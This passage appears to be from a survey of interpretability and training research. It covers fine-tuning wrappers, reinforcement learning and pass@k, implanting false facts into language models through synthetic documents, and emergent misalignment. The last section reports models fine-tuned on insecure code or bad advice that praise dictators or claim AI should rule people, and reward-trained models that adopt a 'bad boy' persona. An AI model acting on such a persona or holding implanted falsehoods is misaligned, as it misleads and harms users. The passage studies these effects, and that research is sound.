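The formula also includes the effect of weight decay in b. Grokking in Nanda and colleagues' networks depended on weight decay or a similar pressure, so comparison with training examples can't fully explain it.

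The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but it doesn't support the conclusion about representations. An architecture makes available the gradients of the network at every possible setting of its weights. "Selecting" from a set that large is hardly different from what other researchers call learning features.

### Wrappers around old abilities

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights that already encode useful features, so reweighting those features could achieve a great deal. Developers also usually take steps ten to a thousand times smaller in fine-tuning than in pretraining, according to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered a network's underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper", a small extra transformation of an existing ability's output.

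In their main experiment, they pretrained a small transformer on several tasks, including counting a given letter in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting practice was on the letter *a* and 0.1% on *b*. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The network could get every answer right by counting *a* and adding 1. It did well on new strings only if they had the same pattern, so it had apparently learned this shortcut.

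Jain and colleagues used three tests to find out whether the fine-tuned network could still count *a*:

- They removed the neurons whose deletion most improved counting of *a*. After a fine-tuning run with small steps, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one.
- They trained a probe on the activations, and it could still read off the number of *a*'s.
- They fine-tuned the network again on its original task. It counted *a* perfectly after about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had first learned to count *b* took 4,500 steps, and managed it only with larger steps. When the original pretraining had included more practice on *b*, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

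The first test is the most convincing, because deleting a few neurons could hardly create an ability to count. The probe shows only that the information was present, and the difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large.

The researchers repeated two of the tests on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, a separate classifier detected twists in only 12% of a model's stories, the same rate as for a control model that had never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the rate was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control, which suggests that the first model had kept much of its ability to write twists after losing the disposition to do so.

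Fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a wrapper. When the training steps were larger and the data contained no shortcut, it changed which letters a network attended to. Small steps and the shortcut both made a wrapper more likely, so the experiments show that fine-tuning can change behaviour while leaving the underlying abilities intact, but not that it always does.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

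Since 2025, researchers have asked the same question about reinforcement learning, or training by reward. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared the weights of ten publicly available models before and after such training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reward directly from a base model for more than 8,000 steps. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

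The changed weights were spread over nearly all parts of the networks. Reinforcement learning also used over 99% of the possible independent ways to change each table of weights. A low-rank adapter, which is a small set of added weights trained while the original model stays frozen, can use only a few. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models did as well as or better than the models from the first runs on every test, and more than 90% of their weights were the same to within 0.00001.

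Reinforcement learning appears to change few weights in large part because of rounding, so this pattern alone doesn't show that it finds the few weights that matter. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026), a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears in this format. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008 before the model's behavior changes, and a typical step in reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small changes accumulate, so the change would register after about 26 steps in the same direction.

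Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value. They also cite a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that these weights do change when training uses full precision throughout. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable with large steps, so developers use smaller ones than when they fine-tune on examples, which helps explain why it changes fewer weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had emphasised another cause, that reinforcement learning mostly trains a model on text it was already likely to write. In support of this, they found similarly few changes when a model was fine-tuned on its own correct answers.

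Later counts confirm the difference but make the proportions less certain. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a count that allowed for the smallest difference bfloat16 can record, which depends on the size of the weight. It reports that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on examples left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the changes spread to more weights as reinforcement learning continues, while accuracy goes up and down.

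We can't tell whether training was lazy by counting the weights that changed. Both weights of the two-weight network change whether or not training is lazy, but they move less relative to their starting values when it is. Changing very few weights can also have large effects. In the Picbreeder skull, changing a single weight opened the mouth.

### What pass@k measures

A more direct question is whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks each final answer or runs the model's code against tests. They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of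 at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning raises that rate to 90% for the first problem and lowers it to 0% for the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell steadily.

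They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and adds no fundamentally new ones. Two other results support this. On a hard mathematics competition, the trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model couldn't. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's written solutions, although the researchers checked this for only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every k.

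A base model might also reach correct answers by luck when it has hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had written at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 it had solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The pattern was the same on a set of programming tests, which lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass.

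*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion after excluding lucky guesses. It counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. The result depends on how reliably the study's verifier judged the reasoning, but it covers more attempts than anyone could check by hand.

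Even if every success counted were genuine, the two sides could interpret the same pass@k scores differently. Yue and colleagues take scores at large k to show which problems a model can solve, so in their view a trained model that scores below its base model there has gained no new abilities. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model has some chance of writing *any* solution. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would form a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they keep k at realistic values. The cutoff for what a model "can solve" is therefore a choice. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of solving it in 128, so it would almost certainly be counted as unable to solve it. If training raised its success rate to 90%, it would seem odd to say that training had only made the model use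 an existing ability more often.

The other side also objects to the choice of problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, point out that if a base model can already solve most of the problems with enough attempts, rewarding correct answers does little to make it learn anything new. An average over easy and hard problems can then hide real gains on the hard ones, which they call the "reranking illusion".

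### Building new skills from old ones

To avoid the problem, Yuan and colleagues invented tasks that couldn't have been in the model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". In the first stage, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model until it could apply each function from its name alone. In the second, they trained it on combinations such as func_2(func_16(x)), without showing it the definitions. They then tested it on combinations of functions left out of the second stage.

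| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions, with two functions | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reward, on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reward on problems with two functions also solved about 15% of problems with four. On difficult combinations where the base model rarely succeeded even with many attempts, pass@k rose substantially. After training, most of the model's mistakes came from misapplying a single function, and it less often ignored or misunderstood how the functions fitted together. Training only on combinations of string functions also made a model better at longer problems in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. That model had separately learned the game's basic operations.

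This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability. The new ability had to build on ones the model already had, and training worked only when the problems required combining them. That second condition may explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found less transfer. In that study, reward training on separate mathematical skills improved those skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them, and performance didn't improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills could fail to teach their combination, although training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

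*Select and Improve* (2026) adds a condition to Yuan and colleagues' account. Its models learned to solve chains of small algebra problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reward training on chains of three to five problems helped only if the earlier fine-tuning examples had included some chains of two, even though the model could solve each problem separately without them. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

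The way reward training works may partly explain this. A common algorithm, which Yuan and colleagues used, collects several answers to the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem. With eight answers, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success, but a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 0.8% chance. Yuan's model could probably already solve some two-function problems, perhaps because ordinary text and code contain many nested instructions. A model that started on chains of three to five functions might almost never have received a reward.

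Larger experiments with ordinary mathematics also found transfer to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that a model needed the answer to the first to solve the second. It trained models with 4 to 30 billion weights on these pairs, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest averaged 69% correct, against 40% for a model of the same size trained on single problems, and the largest averaged 78% against 58%. But these are average success rates, so Yue and colleagues could still argue that the base models would have solved the same problems with enough attempts.

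How well models combine calculations also depends on how the calculations are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Reward training carried over to problems with more numbers and to trees of unfamiliar shapes, so the models were evidently reusing the smaller calculations. They learned shallow trees with evenly divided work before deep, lopsided ones. Trees with most of the work on the right remained harder than others of the same depth. A completely general procedure for combining calculations shouldn't depend so much on which side the harder part is on.

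*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning as building reliable strategies from weak procedural ingredients in the base model. This is compatible with much of what Yue and colleagues observed. Suppose a solution needs five steps and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It completes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 59% of the time. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, using steps it could already sometimes perform.

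Jain's wrapper was also a combination, since the network counted *a* and then added 1. But it failed as soon as the pattern in the strings changed, whereas Yuan's model could combine functions that it had never practised combining. Accuracy alone can't show whether Yuan's model needed new features to do this. Researchers could look for a component that passes the result of one function to the next, and remove it. If the model could still apply each function separately but failed at every combination, training would have added a shared mechanism of the kind that Davies required for a tacit rule, and left the old abilities intact.

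## Does training a model to assert something make it believe it?

Suppose developers fine-tune a language model on text that gives the usual temperature for baking cakes as 450°F, when it is really 350°F. If a user then asks for the usual temperature, the model answers 450°F. It may have come to believe this, or it may only have learned to give that answer to that question. The difference depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have two main accounts.

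### Two accounts of belief

According to the representational account, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays a particular role in thought and action. If a baker believes that cakes need 450°F, she has a state with that content, which makes her turn the dial to 450 when she wants a cake. It also makes her leave out her baking paper if she believes the paper is safe only up to 425°F. A belief has to meet the information and use conditions for representations, but that isn't enough, because people also represent things they doubt or merely imagine.

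On the dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, reason and act as if it were true. In Gilbert Ryle's example from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin says so readily, objects when others deny it, draws conclusions from it, skates warily and warns other skaters. For Ryle, believing consists in having these tendencies, not in some further state that they are signs of. Eric Schwitzgebel's "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002) develops the view by associating each belief with a cluster of dispositions that people expect of a believer, including dispositions to feel certain things, such as surprise on learning that the belief is false. Someone with only part of the cluster is in between believing and not believing, and there may be no further fact about what they really believe.

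### Goldstein and Levinstein's argument

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider a model's representations separately from its dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of the two. They think the evidence for representations is strong, citing the information and use conditions, structural correspondence, models' ability to reason about the world, and selection by training.

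Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. On interpretationism, which is closely related to the dispositional account, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal states are like. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be attributed together, so the answer "450°F" is evidence that a model believes it only if the model also aims to tell the truth. The most serious obstacle is that a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs and desires that explains everything it does.

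They suggest two responses. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. Both responses make it harder to claim that training installs beliefs. In the first case, training installs only a tendency to produce agents that have certain beliefs, and in the second, a model's assertions are poor evidence of what it believes.

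Models that carry out long programming tasks provide newer evidence. They write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when it fails, and beliefs and desires seem a natural explanation for this behavior. But the user supplies the goal, and each session starts with no memory of the last one. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires.

Millière and Buckner describe the sceptical view that attributing beliefs to language models is a category error, and a milder view that it is a useful fiction. A more specific objection is that a believer must represent something *as true*, and nobody has a reliable way to detect this in a model. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies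 truth, such as the style of a simple positive sentence in Wikipedia.

Grace Helton argues that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence. A model's weights don't change after training, so by this standard they contain no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can adjust to evidence in its prompt. Its activations could therefore contain beliefs, while its weights contain only fixed representations that still guide what it does.

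### How weights might store a fact

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Each neuron's incoming weights form a key, a pattern that the neuron responds to. Its outgoing weights form a value, which the neuron adds to the activations whenever the pattern occurs. A layer that detects "France" in a question about capitals could then add a value that makes "Paris" more likely.

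Kevin Meng and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to edit single facts. To locate a fact, they garbled the subject's name in the input, then restored the original activations at one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. The most effective places included feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the name. They then treated one table of weights in such a layer, W, as a store in which a key k retrieves the value Wk. The simplest change that makes k retrieve a new value v is

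W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The output for another key q shifts by the change in the output for k, multiplied by (k·q)/(k·k). An edit that changes France's capital to Rome therefore has no effect on a subject whose key has a dot product of zero with France's, but it does affect subjects with similar keys. Meng's method and its successors adjust the formula to protect other facts.

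In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether this kind of tracing predicts which layers are best to edit, and found that it hardly does. They could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located it. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer's weights can determine the answer, but not that they stored the fact beforehand.

Editing a fact into a model also changes fewer related answers than we would expect if the model believed the fact. According to *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), Meng's methods generalise better than simple fine-tuning on the new fact, but all editing methods suffer from the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to infer "B is A".

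### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The models could then answer what Barrington had directed, but not who had directed the film. A reversed statement has to follow from the original, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always give a valid inference. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice", not "Bob's husband is Alice".

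The training loss may explain why this happens. In the sentence about Barrington, her name comes before the film, so the network learns to predict the film from her name. It learns to predict her name only from the text before it, and no term in the loss rewards predicting the director from the film. The network therefore seems to acquire a one-way association, with her name as the key and the film as the value.

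Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tested this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). In their simplest task, they trained small networks from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, showing 19,800 in both directions and the other 200 in only one. When tested on those 200 in the direction they hadn't seen, networks with ordinary next-token training got close to 0% right, despite all the examples of reversal.

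The researchers then tried two kinds of training in which a network has to predict the first name after seeing the second. One blanks out words anywhere in a sentence and lets the network use the text on both sides. The other keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with blanks before the complete sentence. The last column shows what happened when they never blanked out the first name:

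| Reversed facts | Text on both sides | Copy with blanks first | First name never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The table shows that neither of the two successful methods works unless the network has to predict the first name. It doesn't show which method is better, because the two used different pretrained models in the last two rows.

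Even the successful networks may have learned two associations rather than one fact usable in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations just before a network answered the forward and reversed questions, and found them far apart. They also looked for a consistent difference between a fact and its reverse, which would suggest a general operation for reversing facts. With the second kind of training, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts.

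They take this to mean that each direction is stored separately. That fits the ablation well, but the distances alone are weaker evidence. The two questions have different answers, so the activations would probably differ even if both answers came from a shared store. The classifier could also have missed a more complicated, nonlinear operation for reversing facts.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute that the reversal curse is a fundamental limit of models that predict the next token. A model with one billion weights answered 50% of reversed questions correctly after fine-tuning on their modified data, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with their data.

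The curse applies to facts stored in a model's weights. Models use information in a prompt much more flexibly. A model that has learned about Barrington in only one direction has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. On the representational account, it may have stored an association that starts from her name rather than content it can use for inference in general. People have one-way associations too. Most can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it, but they can usually work out the earlier letter.

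### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carried out the most thorough test of what happens when a model learns to assert something false. They used 24 false facts, divided into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what a model already knows:

| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
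| Before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself using methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

For each fact, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. They then tried to implant the fact in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, in three ways:

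- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Editing.** They split the description into single claims and entered them in the weights with AlphaEdit, a descendant of Meng's method.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** Another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, that presupposed the fact. The researchers then trained a low-rank adapter to predict the text of these documents and of 40,000 ordinary web pages.

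Slocum and colleagues tested how far a fact generalised by giving the models tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. They also tested whether the fact survived challenge. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that presupposed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

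| Test | Prompting | Editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Mostly, except egregious facts | Poor | Mostly, except egregious facts |
| Maintains it under challenge | Often gives way | Poor | Mostly, but less for egregious facts |

AlphaEdit often implanted one part of a fact without the rest. A claim needs some context to make sense, but AlphaEdit takes its key from the activations at the end of the subject, which also carry information about the preceding words. Adding context therefore ties the new value to that context as well as to the subject.

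Training on documents worked best, but their variety mattered. When the researchers replaced them with the same number of paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Of their results, this one bears most directly on the difference between assertion and belief, because repeating a claim in similar words was enough to make the model assert it but not to make the model use it widely.

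Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in a model trained to reason before answering, then told it to look for contradictions, using up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. With the cake fact, it sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F.

The false claims that were hard to instil were mostly those to which the original model gave a low probability. The probability it gave the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variance in most of the results. One hard case was an inverse cube law of gravity. The fine-tuned model used this law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But the model could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text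 that stated it.

### Does it look like knowledge inside?

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim had been implanted by prompting or by training on documents. But the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of belief, and such probes also have trouble with negations.

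In a stricter second test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 subjects they hadn't altered. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true statements from false ones, counting the implanted falsehoods as false, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe recognised most implanted falsehoods as false. But when the model had learned them from documents, the probe missed all those about events after the training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

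A probe may recognise a falsehood even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. The researchers found that one such probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, so the probe may have detected the style in which the model learned a fact. It also relied on features for hypothetical situations, which could mean that the model treats some implanted facts more like suppositions.

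### Belief or pretence

A model might also learn to play someone who believes a false fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training on synthetic documents doesn't rule this out, so researchers still have to establish what the trained model believes.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against pretence. When they instructed a model to pretend that a fact was true, it answered ordinary questions accordingly but often stopped asserting the fact when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on documents kept asserting it much more consistently. This makes it less likely that they were deliberately pretending, as the instructed model was, but a role learned through training might also persist when a model is told to scrutinise its reasoning.

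The researchers also put a notice above every training document, saying it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even when it specified which parts were false. When asked, the original model could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy, but training still rewarded it for predicting their claims.

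The outcome was different when the researchers trained a model on conversations that each began with a list of false facts and an instruction to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the facts as true. Training had rewarded it for asserting them but hadn't given it a general disposition to do so. The researchers suggest that the updates affected a part of the model used for role-play. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt already made the required replies highly probable, so the errors and the resulting changes to the model's weights were small.

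### What the two accounts imply

On the dispositional account, a model trained on varied documents about a plausible fact comes close to believing it. It asserts the fact, uses it in distantly related tasks, answers consistently with it in languages the documents didn't use, and defends it. The model trained on the inverse cube law is one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, since it calculates with the law but rejects it when asked to find errors. However, Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers in several tests, and hedging is also a disposition that counts against full belief.

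Resistance to argument isn't always a sign of belief. A person who believed that cakes bake at 450°F might well change their mind when someone pointed out the contradictions, and Helton's standard requires believers to be able to do so. The relevant comparison is with how firmly the model defends facts it learned in the ordinary way. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that training on documents about a single false fact made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, so some of their apparent belief may be general credulity.

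On the representational account, it is less clear whether the model believes an implanted fact. The probe results suggest that models represent the most plausible implanted facts much as they represent true ones. But probes alone can't show that the model uses the difference they detect. The reversal curse also gives reason to doubt that all the model's answers come from one stored content. The documents state a fact in many ways and orders, so training could have produced a separate association for each use. A researcher could test this, as in Evans's damage test, by disabling the mechanism behind one use of the cake fact and checking whether the others fail too.

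Sutradhar and Roger's main experiment shows how far the two accounts can diverge. They trained a model with eight billion weights on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. When they then put new false facts in the tag, the model often treated them as its own knowledge, inventing supporting details and dismissing the truth as outdated. On simple questions, the original model acted on such a fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. The rate was 65% for a version trained on 100 facts and 86% for one trained on 10,000. When the original model processed a false fact, a readout of its activations picked up words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words were no more prominent for false facts than for true ones.

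The trained model abandoned its claims more easily under pressure than models trained on a single fact. But while a fact is in the tag, the model has many of the dispositions of a believer, and it may have an internal state that represents the fact as true. These dispositions and any such state disappear when the tag is removed. The weights contain only a general disposition to treat whatever is in the tag as true, not the new fact itself.

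## Why does training on a narrow behaviour change other behaviour?

Slocum and colleagues wrote varied documents so that a false fact would spread to tasks the documents never mentioned. The effects of fine-tuning can also spread in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or claimed that AI should rule over people.

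The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues used three controls to narrow down the cause:

- They fine-tuned a model on secure code. It gave no misaligned answers, so training on code was not enough.
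- They fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It showed much less unprompted malice than the insecure-code model, which still refused most harmful requests. The insecure-code model therefore hadn't just lost its tendency to refuse.
- They kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a class on computer security. The misalignment largely disappeared.

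In the security-class control, the model learned to predict the same replies, so the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment. But Nadaf didn't find less misalignment with the security-class requests in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Versions trained on the original requests gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the security-class requests. The effect of the stated purpose may therefore depend on the model.

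### What fine-tuning strengthens inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields other than coding, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Bad advice also caused misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

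To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They had 2.1 million features to search, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 of those whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned.
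3. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the misalignment went away.
4. They read the texts that activated these features most strongly.

Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also became more active even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which no misaligned answers appeared in the tests. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

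Reward training produced the same kind of misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less information about how to misbehave than a written example. Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

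Models trained on different bad advice also seem to share some of the machinery that produces misaligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they looked for the attention heads that did most to move the activations in a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model:

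| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The heads evidently contribute to misaligned answers on many subjects, as Davies's idea of a common causal factor requires. The test used only nine questions, and because all three copies began with the same weights, it can't show whether unrelated models would use similar components.

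### Selecting a character

These findings suggest an explanation we can call the persona account. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, because predicting what someone will write next requires a sense of what they are like. Fine-tuning then makes some characters more likely than others. A character who gives harmful advice about medicine would probably also give harmful advice about money, so training on narrow examples can change behaviour on many subjects.

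A simplified calculation shows how few examples this might take. Suppose a model gives 99% of the weight to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one. Bayes' rule tells us how the weights should change after one reply with insecure code:

| | Ordinary request | Request for a security class |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the helpful character writes insecure code | 0.1% | 90% |
| Chance that the malicious character does | 50% | 90% |
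| Weight on the malicious character beforehand | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on the malicious character afterwards | 83% | 1% |

Insecure code is strong evidence of malice when it follows an ordinary request but no evidence when it follows a request for teaching material, which would explain the result of Betley's control. Gradient descent would shift such a mixture in the same direction as Bayes' rule, although it doesn't apply the rule. If a softmax over scores set the characters' weights, the gradient would change each character's score in proportion to its new weight minus its old weight in the table.

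Some of the evidence that the characters exist before fine-tuning comes from Nadaf, who had an unmodified model read the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the kind of speaker described. This difference involved much the same part of the activations in four unrelated fields. Removing that part throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared part to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

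The removal result is weaker than it looks, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour from the bad advice, so it had nothing to generalise. Nadaf's model had also been through instruction training, so his experiment doesn't establish that the characters came from pretraining.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for where the characters came from. They found features in four other models that could cause or suppress misalignment, then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with those features. The search returned recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the persona account, but a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. To find out whether the stories helped create these features, researchers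 would have to pretrain a model without such stories.

The original model also affects where misalignment appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies from question to question, and that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

If fine-tuning only selects a character, it should be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but left it more likely to write insecure code than the secure-code training did. This suggests that the broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are partly separate. Jain and colleagues' wrappers likewise changed what a network did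 without removing its earlier abilities.

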